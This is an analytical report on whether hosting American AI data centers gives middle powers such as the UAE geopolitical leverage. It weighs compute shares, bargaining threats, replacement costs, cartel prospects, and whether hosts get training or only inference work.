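# Whether hosting foreign AI compute gives a middle power geopolitical leverage

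## What is hosted AI compute, and what would count as leverage?

AI compute is the computing capacity, mainly specialised chips in data centers, that companies use to build and run AI models. Hosted compute is the part located in one country but owned, operated or mostly used by companies from another. Governments, including those in Abu Dhabi and Oslo, have invited American companies to install large clusters of these chips in their countries. They are attracted partly by construction spending, jobs and tax revenue, and some also hope for political benefits. The Middle East Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that Gulf governments think a major role in both energy and computing could give them new bargaining power in the coming decades.

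The idea that hosting foreign AI compute gives a country leverage appeals especially to middle powers, meaning states with significant economic or diplomatic weight other than the United States and China. Whether it is correct depends on what the host country controls after the chips arrive and what it could credibly threaten or offer.

### What stands on the site, and who has a hand in it

An AI data center is a very large building, or a campus of them, containing thousands of chips, the network that lets those chips work as one machine, and the cooling and power equipment that keeps them running. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, cites Bank of America research that puts computing equipment, mainly chips and servers, at about 80 percent of the capital cost. Companies replace that equipment every three to six years. Most of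 the remaining cost is for buildings, generators and cooling, which last longer.

According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, will cost $32 billion, need enough electricity for the population of Seattle, and have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

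A country that hosts a foreign AI data center has more than hardware within its borders. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026) lists proprietary software, training data and model weights among the assets inside such a site. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run the model. A site may therefore be worth more than its machines to a thief or a hostile government.

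Data centers handle both training, the computation that produces or improves a model, and inference, the computation that runs a finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. Distance from users slows each answer, so location matters far more for inference than for training.

Five parties usually have a stake in a hosted cluster. The host is the state where the cluster is located. The operator runs the site and often owns the chips; many operators are hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run very large cloud data centers worldwide. A chip maker, most often Nvidia, supplies the processors. The main user may be a frontier lab, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that develops the most capable models. It is typically a tenant, since most such developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The US government, through the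 Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), decides which buyers and countries may receive controlled chips. One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, designs chips, runs data centers and owns the lab Google DeepMind, and it holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power by Phillips-Robins and colleagues' count.

### Three layers of control

Because many parties are involved in a single cluster, *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu) divides the question of whose compute it is into three narrower ones. It asks how much AI compute a country has on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the companies whose chips power them. Control can exist at any of these layers, and a country with a lot of compute on its territory may have no companies that own the data centers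 or supply the chips.

Hawkins and colleagues applied the scheme to nine leading public cloud providers, which together have about 70 percent of the world market, and found that a country's standing depended on the layer they looked at. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, linked data centers), 132 of which had AI chips. Those 132 were in just 33 countries, 24 of which had the equipment for training. The study leaves out clusters that companies build purely for their own use, and a count of regions is a poor measure of how many chips each one contains.

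Across the AI industry, the country where an activity takes place can differ from the country where the company behind it is based. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records where each activity takes place and where the companies behind it are headquartered. Swiss companies supply nine of the elements, but only one of those involves production in Switzerland. Vietnam has four activities on its territory and one that a Vietnamese company supplies. Liu and Turobov caution that neither the location of an activity nor the headquarters of its supplier is enough by itself to establish government control.

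Phillips-Robins and colleagues use the example of a data center that Microsoft builds in Kenya. Because the site is on Kenyan territory, Kenyan officials can inspect it and Kenyan courts have jurisdiction over the people who work there. Its power also comes from Kenya. But the operator takes instructions from its headquarters in the United States, and Kenya cannot renew or expand the site without advanced chips and networking gear from foreign suppliers. Hosting also doesn't automatically give the state control of the models that run there, which fall behind unless the provider keeps updating them. Kenya would therefore host the cluster without controlling it at either of the other two layers.

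A government can restrict foreign access to AI through the company that provides it. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, by consensusdrift, recounts that on June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both for every customer. The order was based on who was using the models, so a foreign customer would have lost access wherever the chips were.

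A government with a data center inside its borders can still tax the operator, require local partners, and insist that certain data stay in the country. It may also have legal authority to make the company disclose data or change its operations, one of the risks Brookings lists for the United States. The government can also more easily get a meeting with a company that has invested billions in a local site than with one that sells its services from another continent.

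### Where the world's compute stands

The United States has far more AI compute on its territory than any other country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributed about 75 percent of the total performance in its dataset to the United States and 15 percent to China. The European Union had less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute that year, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

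The most recent estimate comes from customs records. In October 2026, Epoch AI calculated that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself (*Geopolitics of AI*). That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries, including the Gulf states and every American ally. The difference between this 72 percent and the earlier estimate of 75 percent does not indicate American decline, because the two estimates use different methods. If anything, the concentration is growing. The United States took 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's work.

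Chip counts can be a misleading measure of computing capacity. According to the same report, China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. Analysts therefore often measure capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

Ownership is about as concentrated as location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These companies also own data centers abroad, including some of the 18 percent of compute located outside the United States and China, so the share that middle powers both host and own is smaller still.

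### A test for leverage

In this report, leverage means the ability to change another party's decision by credibly threatening a loss or offering a gain. A country can be important, or well liked in Washington, without having leverage.

In a simple bargaining model, a threat must meet two conditions. Suppose a host threatens to shut down a cluster unless the target meets a demand. The threat can work only if the target would lose more from the shutdown (*L*) than from conceding (*C*). It is credible only if the host would lose less by carrying it out (*K*) than by backing down (*B*), where *B* includes what it hoped to gain and any embarrassment. If the target is unsure whether the host will follow through and puts the chance of a shutdown at *p*, the first condition becomes *pL* > *C*.

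Whether an operator should give in to a host's threat depends on how much work it can move elsewhere and how likely the host is to follow through, as a rough example shows. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with recent Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Electricity costs less than a tenth of revenue, so an operator saves little by standing idle. Suppose a host threatens to cut the power for three months unless the operator accepts a new tax worth $300 million. If the operator has nowhere else to run the work, it would lose almost $600 million, so it should pay. If it can save two thirds of that revenue by moving customers to spare chips in another country, the loss drops to about $200 million and it should refuse. It should also refuse if it has no spare chips but sees only a 40 percent chance that the host will cut the power,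 because its expected loss is then about $240 million.

A host's leverage also depends on its own outside options. If it shuts a site, it loses tax revenue and worries future investors, and the US government may refuse the next export licence, which a seller needs to send controlled chips abroad. An alternative chip supplier would make a refusal bearable, but most hosts don't yet have much of an alternative. Huawei is the obvious candidate, and Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

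Leverage also depends on whose decision the host wants to change. A $600 million loss would get the full attention of the company that runs the site, but it is less than a thousandth of the roughly $670 billion that the biggest American technology companies are spending on compute clusters this year. A host may well be able to push an operator into a local concession and still be unable to change White House policy on tariffs or arms sales.

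The same logic applies to offers, with gains in place of losses. The other side has to gain more than it gives up, and it has to believe that the host will deliver. Chatham House, the British think tank, says the United Arab Emirates used its capital, energy and geopolitical position to win substantial concessions when it tied itself to American AI. The country had those assets before it had the clusters, so the concessions are evidence that money and electricity give a host influence, but they leave open whether the finished data center adds any.

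### The indispensability claim

There are two arguments that the finished data center adds influence. The first, the indispensability claim, is that a host gains leverage because nobody can replace its clusters quickly or cheaply.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a country or coordinated bloc with a meaningful share of the world's AI infrastructure could gain a position something like that of OPEC's members in the oil market. They think even a single-digit share would probably be enough to do real damage if the host could credibly threaten to take it offline. In his 2025 essay *Datacenter Delusions*, Anton Leicht explains that countries can store oil and gas but not the output of an AI model, so an interruption does harm immediately. Replacing the lost capacity is slow, since a large site takes about two years to build even in the fastest countries. A host could also restrict supply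 without announcing an embargo. Leicht notes that oil producers have long done this through "necessary repairs" and convenient energy shortages.

The Pax Silica Declaration, a State Department initiative on AI and supply chains, states that the 21st century runs on compute and the minerals behind it, as the 20th ran on oil and steel. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* notes that Qatar and the Emirates have both signed it. Brookings also warns that if large parts of the American AI industry come to depend on sites abroad, host states may acquire "structural leverage" over US decisions, which the cost of relocation would make hard to undo.

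The standard examples of an indispensable country are the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Taiwan, home of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Rivals cannot copy what those companies do. Hosted compute is easier to replace, because a cluster consists largely of equipment that anyone with a licence, money and electricity can install elsewhere. Brookings itself thinks AI data centers are unlikely ever to reach Taiwan's degree of concentration. A host therefore has leverage only if it has so much capacity that others would notice its loss and need a long time to replace it. Leicht sets out the mechanism but doubts that more than one or two middle powers are anywhere near that point.

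### The hostage claim

The hostage claim is that a host gains leverage because it could seize, switch off or damage the clusters on its soil, whatever its share of the market. Governments have good reason not to say this publicly. The clearest statement again comes from Leicht, who treats such action as a last resort.

Leicht imagines a serious escalation between the United States and China in which both sides believe that AI capability will decide the outcome. A Gulf state with a very large stock of American chips could then change sides and take the chips with it. Leicht suggests that a net difference of two million H100-equivalents at a critical moment might be substantial leverage. But he is clear that in ordinary times, when the relationship is mainly commercial, taking the chips would be "strategic suicide", since the host would never receive another shipment.

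The claim that hosting gives leverage is strongest when the host only needs to deny the owner use of the cluster. A government that wants to use seized machines has to keep them running without their suppliers, but it can stop them by disabling the cooling, transformers or generators, which Brookings notes can take a large cluster offline. If the site holds the weights of a leading model, even a small host may have something whose theft would alarm the US government.

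On the bargaining test, the target's loss could be enormous, but the threat's credibility is weak. In peacetime, the host would lose far more by carrying out the threat than it could gain from almost any demand. That could change in a great-power crisis, particularly if China offered to make up the host's loss. But American officials can anticipate this, and the more plausible a host's defection looks, the stronger their reasons to keep the best chips and the most valuable model weights out of that country.

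## How much of the world's compute must a country host before its withdrawal hurts?

Most people who claim that hosting compute makes a country indispensable don't say how much it must host, though a host that can switch off a tenth of the world's compute is in a very different position from one that can switch off a thousandth. Leicht offers oil as a starting point. A major oil power of the 2010s controlled around 5 percent of world production, so he suggests that a country that wants to become an "AI oil state" should think in terms of a similar share of world compute.

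Leicht offers the 5 percent figure only as a rough guide. Hosts have no equivalent of OPEC in which to agree on cuts, so a single host might need a larger share to have the same effect. But a smaller share might be enough, because nobody can stockpile AI output. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give an even rougher estimate. They think a single-digit share would probably be enough, but they don't derive that judgement from the financial model in their paper.

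### What an AI oil state could do with its share

Leicht expects such a state to gain in four ways. It could rent out capacity on large, profitable contracts. It could restrict world supply and raise the price. In a US–China crisis, it could switch sides and take its chips with it (the hostage claim). And it could sell compute to large economies that realize too late that they have too little. He compares this last case to the diplomatic inroads Qatar made in Berlin when Germany was scrambling to replace Russian gas.

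Only the supply squeeze depends directly on the host's share of the world market. Rental contracts bring in money, but a customer that can rent elsewhere has no reason to change its policy to please the host. Selling to latecomers is a more promising source of leverage, because it depends on how few other sellers the buyer can find. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large AI data center takes about 42 months to build in Germany, so a German government that decided to build one today would have to wait until 2030 to use it.

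The United Arab Emirates seems to want to export AI services. In October 2026 the chief executive of G42, the Emirati AI company that leads the country's largest data center project, presented them as a possible export business, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. These exports might well give Abu Dhabi influence over governments that are short of compute. They would give it much less influence over Washington, since American companies sell the same services.

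### The Emirates against the forecast

In 2025 Leicht thought the Emirates were perhaps the only middle power with a chance of reaching 5 percent of the world's compute. In what he called the absolute best case, where everything went through and the chips came online fast, the country would have about 2 million H100-equivalents through 2026 and up to 20 million in the 2030s, perhaps 5 to 10 percent of world supply. He expected the European Union's planned gigafactories and France's own projects to reach a combined 2 percent or so in early 2027.

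The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the plan behind the forecast, a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi with a first phase of 1 gigawatt, about the output of a typical nuclear power plant. G42 is building that first phase, Stargate UAE, for OpenAI with several American partners.

In late November 2026 the Stargate UAE site was still under construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists its current compute as zero and projects 253,000 H100-equivalents, drawing 200 megawatts, for December. The entry's newest satellite image is a year old, so some chips may be running by now. The Emirates also have other data centers, including one in Ajman that is more than a year late and also due in December. Still, Leicht's 2 million is about eight times the figure projected for Stargate UAE in December.

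The world total has also grown. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the stock of AI chips delivered to buyers tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents. The author expects similar growth in 2026, which would bring the stock to about 60 million. On those figures, Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts will be less than half a percent of the world's AI compute. If the Emirates had installed all 2 million chips on time, they would have had a little over 3 percent.

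Hosting a large share will get harder as the world's stock of compute grows. Epoch AI expects the Emirates to have the full gigawatt running in January 2028, with about 2 million H100-equivalents. If the world's stock grows by a factor of 2.5 to 3 in 2027, that will be just over 1 percent of it. To host 5 percent then, the Emirates would need roughly 4 gigawatts running, which is most of the campus's full capacity.

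After Iranian attacks on data centers in the region, officials are considering splitting the campus into a network of sites across the country, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 says work is progressing as planned.

A host therefore has to keep building just to maintain its share. If a country reaches 5 percent and then receives no more chips while the world's stock keeps tripling every year, its share falls below 2 percent after one year and to about half a percent after two. An oil producer with a large field can hold its position for decades. The United States can also deliberately hold a host's share down. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped compute exports to most countries. The rule is no longer in force, but CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that it showed the world that Washington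 can control access.

A country could conceivably host 5 percent of the world's AI compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that AI data centers will draw more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, so a finished 5-gigawatt project would use a little under 5 percent of that power. Running it around the clock would take about 44 terawatt-hours a year, more than a twentieth of all the electricity the Gulf states produced in 2023. Phillips-Robins and colleagues doubt that the region can support the volume of data centers the world will want.

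### How fast companies can replace a site

How much a withdrawal hurts depends on how long the capacity is unavailable. The best public figures on this come from a financial model that Phillips-Robins and colleagues built to explain why companies put data centers where they do. The model covers twelve years of a hypothetical 100-megawatt site with recent Nvidia chips in each of ten countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Finland, the United Arab Emirates, India, South Korea and Australia.

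The estimate for each country subtracts the costs of construction, equipment, power, staff and tax from the revenue from renting out the chips. It assumes that a chip rents for about $10 an hour at first, that customers use 70 percent of the available hours, and that the chips are replaced every four years. It discounts future cash at about 6 percent a year, so a dollar earned later counts for less. The American site is worth roughly $10 billion over its life, and opening it a year late costs about $550 million of that.

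The build times run from the announcement or the start of construction to the first working chips:

| Country | Months to first operation |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

For most of the other countries, the figure is between two and three years. The figures leave out early planning and land permits, and reaching full capacity is assumed to take another twelve months. A company starting from nothing in the United States would therefore need about three years to replace a lost site completely.

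These estimates involve a good deal of judgement. For the United States, the authors started with 20 projects from Epoch AI's database. Projects with their own power plants took 13 months on average, and those on the public grid took 25. The authors raised these averages to 18 and 30, partly because the database may favor unusually fast projects, and used the midpoint. They have moderate-to-high confidence in the American figure and less in the others. The Emirati figure predates the war with Iran, which they cover in separate scenarios.

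A single project can be much faster. OpenAI got power to the first phase of its data center in Abilene, Texas, in thirteen months. A company that loses a site abroad will usually have others half built, and it can send its next delivery of chips to one of those.

### What losing a gigawatt would cost

Suppose a host shuts down a 1-gigawatt cluster for a year and then lets it run again. In the model, this is equivalent to a one-year delay at ten 100-megawatt sites and costs about $5.5 billion. That is under 1 percent of the roughly $670 billion that the largest American technology companies are spending on compute clusters in 2026.

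That figure is too low, though, because the model estimates the loss from a data center that opens late. A company facing that delay can also buy its chips later and keep the money in the meantime. If a running cluster is shut down, the company has already paid for the chips, which lose value while idle, so its loss is closer to the missing revenue. At nearly $200 million a month for each 100 megawatts, that comes to nearly $24 billion a year for a new, full gigawatt site.

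If the cluster never comes back, the owner also loses the site and everything in it. Epoch AI puts the full cost of Stargate UAE at $37.9 billion.

| What the owner loses | Billion dollars | Share of $670 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A year's delay, by the model's measure | 5.5 | 0.8% |
| A year's revenue from a new, full site | 24 | 3.6% |
| A year's delay and the whole site | 43.4 | 6.5% |
| A year's revenue and the whole site | 61.9 | 9.2% |

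The bottom row uses new-equipment prices, so it overstates the loss for an older site. It could also understate the loss if the owner has no other site under construction and must go without the revenue for two years or more. The American industry could absorb the loss of a gigawatt in either case, though the owner would have a very bad year.

Who bears the loss from a seizure depends largely on who owns the chips. Epoch AI thinks G42, a company controlled by the Emirati president's brother, will probably own the chips at Stargate UAE. If the Emirates then seized them, most of the $37.9 billion would be an Emirati loss, while the American side would lose the use of the machines. The bottom half of the table applies to clusters that an American company owns outright.

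### The same loss for one lab

A site makes up a much larger share of a single tenant's compute than of the world's. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. A 1-gigawatt site running today would be about a fifth of either lab's compute, but only a small part of the world's.

OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. The $5.5 billion from the example is 11 percent of that. If a replacement gigawatt were available, renting it for a year at ordinary market prices would cost nearly half of the $50 billion, minus the rent OpenAI would no longer pay on the lost site.

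The lab would also have to decide what to cut. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between serving customers and research, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). With the same split, a lab that lost a fifth of its compute would have to cut its research compute by 40 percent to keep serving its customers in full, which would hurt, especially with a rival close behind.

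But losing a fifth of its compute might not hurt a lab for long. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, and if that pace continued, the lab would make up the loss in about two months.

The one-fifth figure is already out of date for Stargate UAE. OpenAI forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12, the Emirati gigawatt will be about a twelfth of OpenAI's compute when it is complete. The UAE would matter more only if OpenAI put a much larger share of its growth there, and a lab that sees the danger of a host withdrawing has good reason not to do that.

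### What the sums leave out

The model's $550 million figure covers only one site's rental income and costs. It excludes the losses of a hospital or bank whose software stops working, which could well be larger than the operator's. It also excludes any ground a lab loses to its competitors, although Phillips-Robins and colleagues do describe how better models bring in more customers and help to build the next model.

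A 100-megawatt site is no longer big enough for frontier training, and multiplying it by ten treats one very large cluster as if it were ten small ones. Ten scattered sites can answer as many requests as the large cluster, but a company that needs all its chips in one place for a training run can't simply use them instead.

Finally, the paper assumes that chip rental prices will fall as they have in the past. But if a host suddenly withdrew a large cluster, prices would rise for everyone. How far they rose would depend on how much spare capacity was available elsewhere.

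### No stockpiles, and not much slack

Oil importers can get through a supply cut by using stored oil, which keeps from month to month. AI answers are harder to stockpile because each one depends on a question the operator doesn't know until a user asks it. An operator can save answers to very common requests, but it can't work out in advance what a programmer will need on a given day.

A lab that keeps copies of its model's weights in several countries loses computing time when a site goes down, but it still has the model and can run it wherever it finds available chips.

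Spare AI chips are scarce. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) cites an estimate that the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) the world can serve is growing three to four times a year, while demand is growing about ten times. By May 2026, rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year. With supply this tight, even a modest withdrawal would make customers bid against each other for the remaining chips. This is the best argument that hosting even a small share of the world's compute could give a country leverage.

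The speed of the buildout counts against this. If the world's stock of compute triples in a year, it grows by 5 percent in a little over two weeks, so a host that withdrew 5 percent overnight would set the world as a whole back by about that long. Somebody would still go short, because the new chips already have buyers, but the shortage would shrink every month without any special effort, whereas oil output grows far too slowly to make up a similar loss this way.

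Labs with money can also take over capacity that others are using. The five best-equipped American labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is used for tasks such as recommending Instagram posts. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a rival lab's data center in Memphis, and part of a second one. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI projects for the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. The deal was expensive, but it gave Anthropic the capacity without 24 months of construction.

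Other places want to host this compute too. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* puts a single planned site in Shackelford County, Texas, at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI has also leased a 10-gigawatt campus, ten times the size of Stargate UAE, from a SoftBank company (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). Leicht argues that most middle powers will be competing with great powers and Gulf states that are much better at getting compute running.

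### Is dependence hard to undo?

Brookings is more worried about dependence on overseas sites than these figures suggest it should be. It bases its warning on the cost of relocation, and says a host could use its leverage during a diplomatic dispute or a crisis. It sees the most danger if training clusters that are "costly and slow to reconstitute" gather in a few places abroad. The United States might then have to promise to defend those places.

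The warning applies only if enough of the American AI industry depends on foreign sites, and Brookings gives no figure for how much is enough. The paper is the first in a series and leaves the severity of each risk to later work. It also says that none of the risks necessarily makes hosting abroad unacceptable.

Brookings seems right about a crisis but less right about the long run. In a crisis, the operator can't remove its chips if the host won't let it, and new capacity may be two years away. Leaving is much easier given time, because most of the money in a data center is in equipment that the operator will have to replace within a few years anyway. An operator worried about its host can run the old chips until they wear out and install the next set elsewhere, leaving behind only the building and its cooling system.

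A host's hold on an operator thus lasts about as long as one generation of chips.

### Could hosts form a cartel?

No middle power alone is near Leicht's benchmark of 5 percent of the world's AI compute, so the obvious way to reach it is for several to act together, as what Phillips-Robins and colleagues call a "coordinated bloc". All countries other than the United States and China together hold about 18 percent, so a group of the larger hosts could in principle pass the benchmark.

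Compute is poorly suited to a cartel, however. An oil producer that pumps less this year still has the oil and can sell it later, perhaps at a higher price. Members of a compute cartel would lose revenue as soon as they cut supply, and they could not sell the unused computing time later. Their chips would also keep moving towards obsolescence while idle.

A cartel of host countries wouldn't collect much of the higher price either. That money would go to the owners of the chips still running. Five American companies, including Google and Microsoft, own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, so they could profit from the cartel.

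Each member would also be tempted to host the clusters that the others had shut out. Hosts today are mostly underbidding one another. India offers foreign data center operators a twenty-year tax holiday, and Britain offers discounted electricity in special zones. Both are still trying to attract compute and are far from agreeing to withhold it.

A milder agreement would be easier to keep. Hosts could set a minimum tax or common conditions for local access without leaving any compute idle, and operators would have fewer places to move to for better terms. But the largest host, the United States, would be outside the agreement. It has 72 percent of the world's AI compute, and American states already offer data centers tax breaks.

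## Do host countries get frontier training or only inference?

The clearest public example of frontier training at a named site is in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, according to the company's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The companies behind Stargate UAE and Stargate UK have talked mostly about inference. This matters because a host gains leverage only from work that its guests would struggle to do elsewhere, and some kinds of AI work are much easier to move than others.

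### What each kind of work needs from a site

Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns general patterns from a very large collection of text and other data. In *Built for Purpose?*, a policy brief on Europe's planned AI gigafactories, Sieker (2025) notes that a lab usually pre-trains each base model once and that a run can take weeks on thousands of chips. In each step, the chips divide a batch of data among themselves, calculate how the model's weights should change, and combine their results to update the weights before the next step. One slow or broken chip can hold up all the others, so labs usually want the whole cluster on one site with very fast links, though the site's distance from users doesn't matter.

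In reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training, the model attempts tasks such as coding problems, people or software score the attempts, and the lab adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Sieker thinks that this can take as much compute as pre-training, but that labs can spread it over several sites.

Labs also run research experiments, many of them small training runs that test an idea before anyone commits a large cluster to it. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. The chips in one experiment need good links to each other, but separate experiments can run on different continents.

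Customer inference is the least demanding workload. Each request is independent of the rest, so even a modest site is useful. Being close to users helps a little. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of optical fiber, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. A signal from Abu Dhabi to a user 3,200 kilometers away and back therefore takes about 32 milliseconds, and one to a user 12,000 kilometers away takes about 120. People may notice the difference in a spoken conversation, but they won't notice it in a written answer that takes several seconds or a coding task that runs for an hour.

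Rules about where data may go are probably a stronger reason to run inference locally. Stargate UK, which OpenAI has since paused, was meant to serve finance, national security and other uses that require processing inside the country, according to *OpenAI partners with Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and more*.

Training, research and inference all put model weights on the site. A site that only serves customers doesn't have to hold a lab's unreleased models, but a site used for training or research often does, so it needs much better protection against theft.

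### Reinforcement learning over long distances

Most of the computation in reinforcement learning can go to generating attempts, which engineers call rollouts. The attempts don't depend on one another, so a lab can run them at any site with free chips. The sites send back the finished attempts, and a central cluster uses them to update the model.

*AuroraRL* (2026) describes a system of this kind. Its central trainer runs on a single well-equipped cluster, while the chips that generate rollouts can be in different regions and belong to different cloud companies. These chips use a version of the model at most one step old, so the next update can be sent while they are still generating. If one region falls behind, the others continue.

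The updates are small enough to send over ordinary connections because only about 1 percent of the weights change in each step. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) traces this to rounding. Labs store weights with few digits, and most changes in reinforcement learning are too small to alter the stored number. The trainer can therefore send only the weights that changed. In a live test over the public internet, this cut the data sent more than a hundredfold without affecting training.

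Training the same model with several trainers requires exchanging much more data. For a model with 32 billion weights, the full set of proposed changes takes up 128 gigabytes, and four trainers have to exchange hundreds of gigabytes in every round.

These systems still need testing at the scale of the largest models. *AReaL-DTE* (2026), for example, evaluates a similar approach on models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, which are small by frontier labs' standards. But the basic division of labor suits distant hosts well. A Gulf or Nordic site could do a large share of a lab's reinforcement learning without running the central trainer, as long as the lab is willing to send it the newest weights after every step.

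### Pre-training across several sites

Pre-training is harder to spread across sites because they must repeatedly combine changes to the whole model. Epoch AI analyzed an extreme case, a 10-gigawatt run divided among 23 sites in the eastern United States and joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Each batch would take about 5 seconds to process, so the sites would have to exchange their results within a quarter of a second to keep the slowdown below 5 percent.

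Distance uses only 24 milliseconds of that time. The amount of data is the bigger problem, since the imagined model has 72 trillion parameters and each link would have to carry 6 petabits a second. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers, and concludes that the training run is feasible.

Splitting a training run between sites would be far less practical across an ocean. MAREA, a transatlantic cable, carries 200 terabits a second, so one link in Epoch AI's network would need the capacity of thirty such cables. A site in the Gulf could hardly join a run of that size if it needed a link with that capacity.

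Companies have already trained models at more than one location. Google split Gemini 2.5's training among nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites 1,000 kilometers apart. Google DeepMind has also trained models across several campuses, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of a model trained at many sites coordinated by one company.

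A newer method from Google could make distant hosts more useful. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions using links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centers can provide. It works like this:

1. Each site gets a full copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data.
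2. After a set number of steps (24 in the main experiments), the site sends a central program the difference between its old and new weights for one piece of the model. Different pieces go at different times, which avoids a sudden peak in traffic.
3. The central program merges the differences from the sites that have reported and sends back an updated piece.
4. The sites keep training while this happens, and nobody waits long for a site that is slow or missing.

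*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports results close to those of ordinary training for models with up to 9 billion parameters. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with very frequent failures, Decoupled DiLoCo spent 88 percent of its time on useful work when the chips were divided into eight groups, compared with 58 percent for a conventional system that can drop failed machines.

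The method makes it easier for a lab to use a host's cluster on another continent, but also easier to keep training without it. Google's team removed whole groups of chips during tests, and training continued. Suppose a lab spreads a 100-day run equally over eight countries and one of them pulls out halfway through. The other seven would need about 57 days to do the remaining 50 days of work, so the model would be about a week late.

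The method may not be ready for the largest models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, from 2025, has 2 trillion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as Google's test model. But Google's team found that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get one. Links between sites can fail, each site needs its own permits, and a future training method might need tighter connections than today's. It thinks companies will turn to networks of sites mainly for clusters of more than 10 gigawatts.

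### What runs where

The case for training abroad is reasonable, since a training cluster can go wherever power is cheap and construction is fast. IFP, an American think tank, argued earlier in the AI boom that most training might have to happen outside the United States unless the country's power generation grew faster.

So far, American companies have found a lot of room for compute at home. In January 2025, OpenAI set out to secure 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States by 2029, and it says it passed that target in just over a year. Securing capacity is much easier than building it, but OpenAI's progress still weakens the argument that labs will soon have to train abroad.

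The table compares three of the largest American sites with projects elsewhere. Most figures for running capacity come from Epoch AI's *Data centers* and count only power for computing equipment. Cooling and other needs add 20 to 50 percent, so Abilene is closer to completion than it looks in the table.

| Site | Operator | Running now | Announced | Stated workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | About 1.4 million H100-equivalents, now exceeded | SpaceXAI's own work; part rented to Anthropic |
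| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | Not established | Anthropic's work; division not established |
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | 1.2 GW | Training, including GPT-5.5, and inference |
| Nusajaya, Malaysia | DayOne | 473 MW | Not established | Not established |
| Stargate UAE | OpenAI and Oracle | None confirmed | 1 GW | Inference and scientific discovery; OpenAI's launch announcement does not mention training |
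| Humain projects, Saudi Arabia | Humain | Not established | More than 6 GW | Not established |
| Stargate UK | OpenAI and partners | Paused | Up to 31,000 Nvidia chips | Work that must stay in the country |

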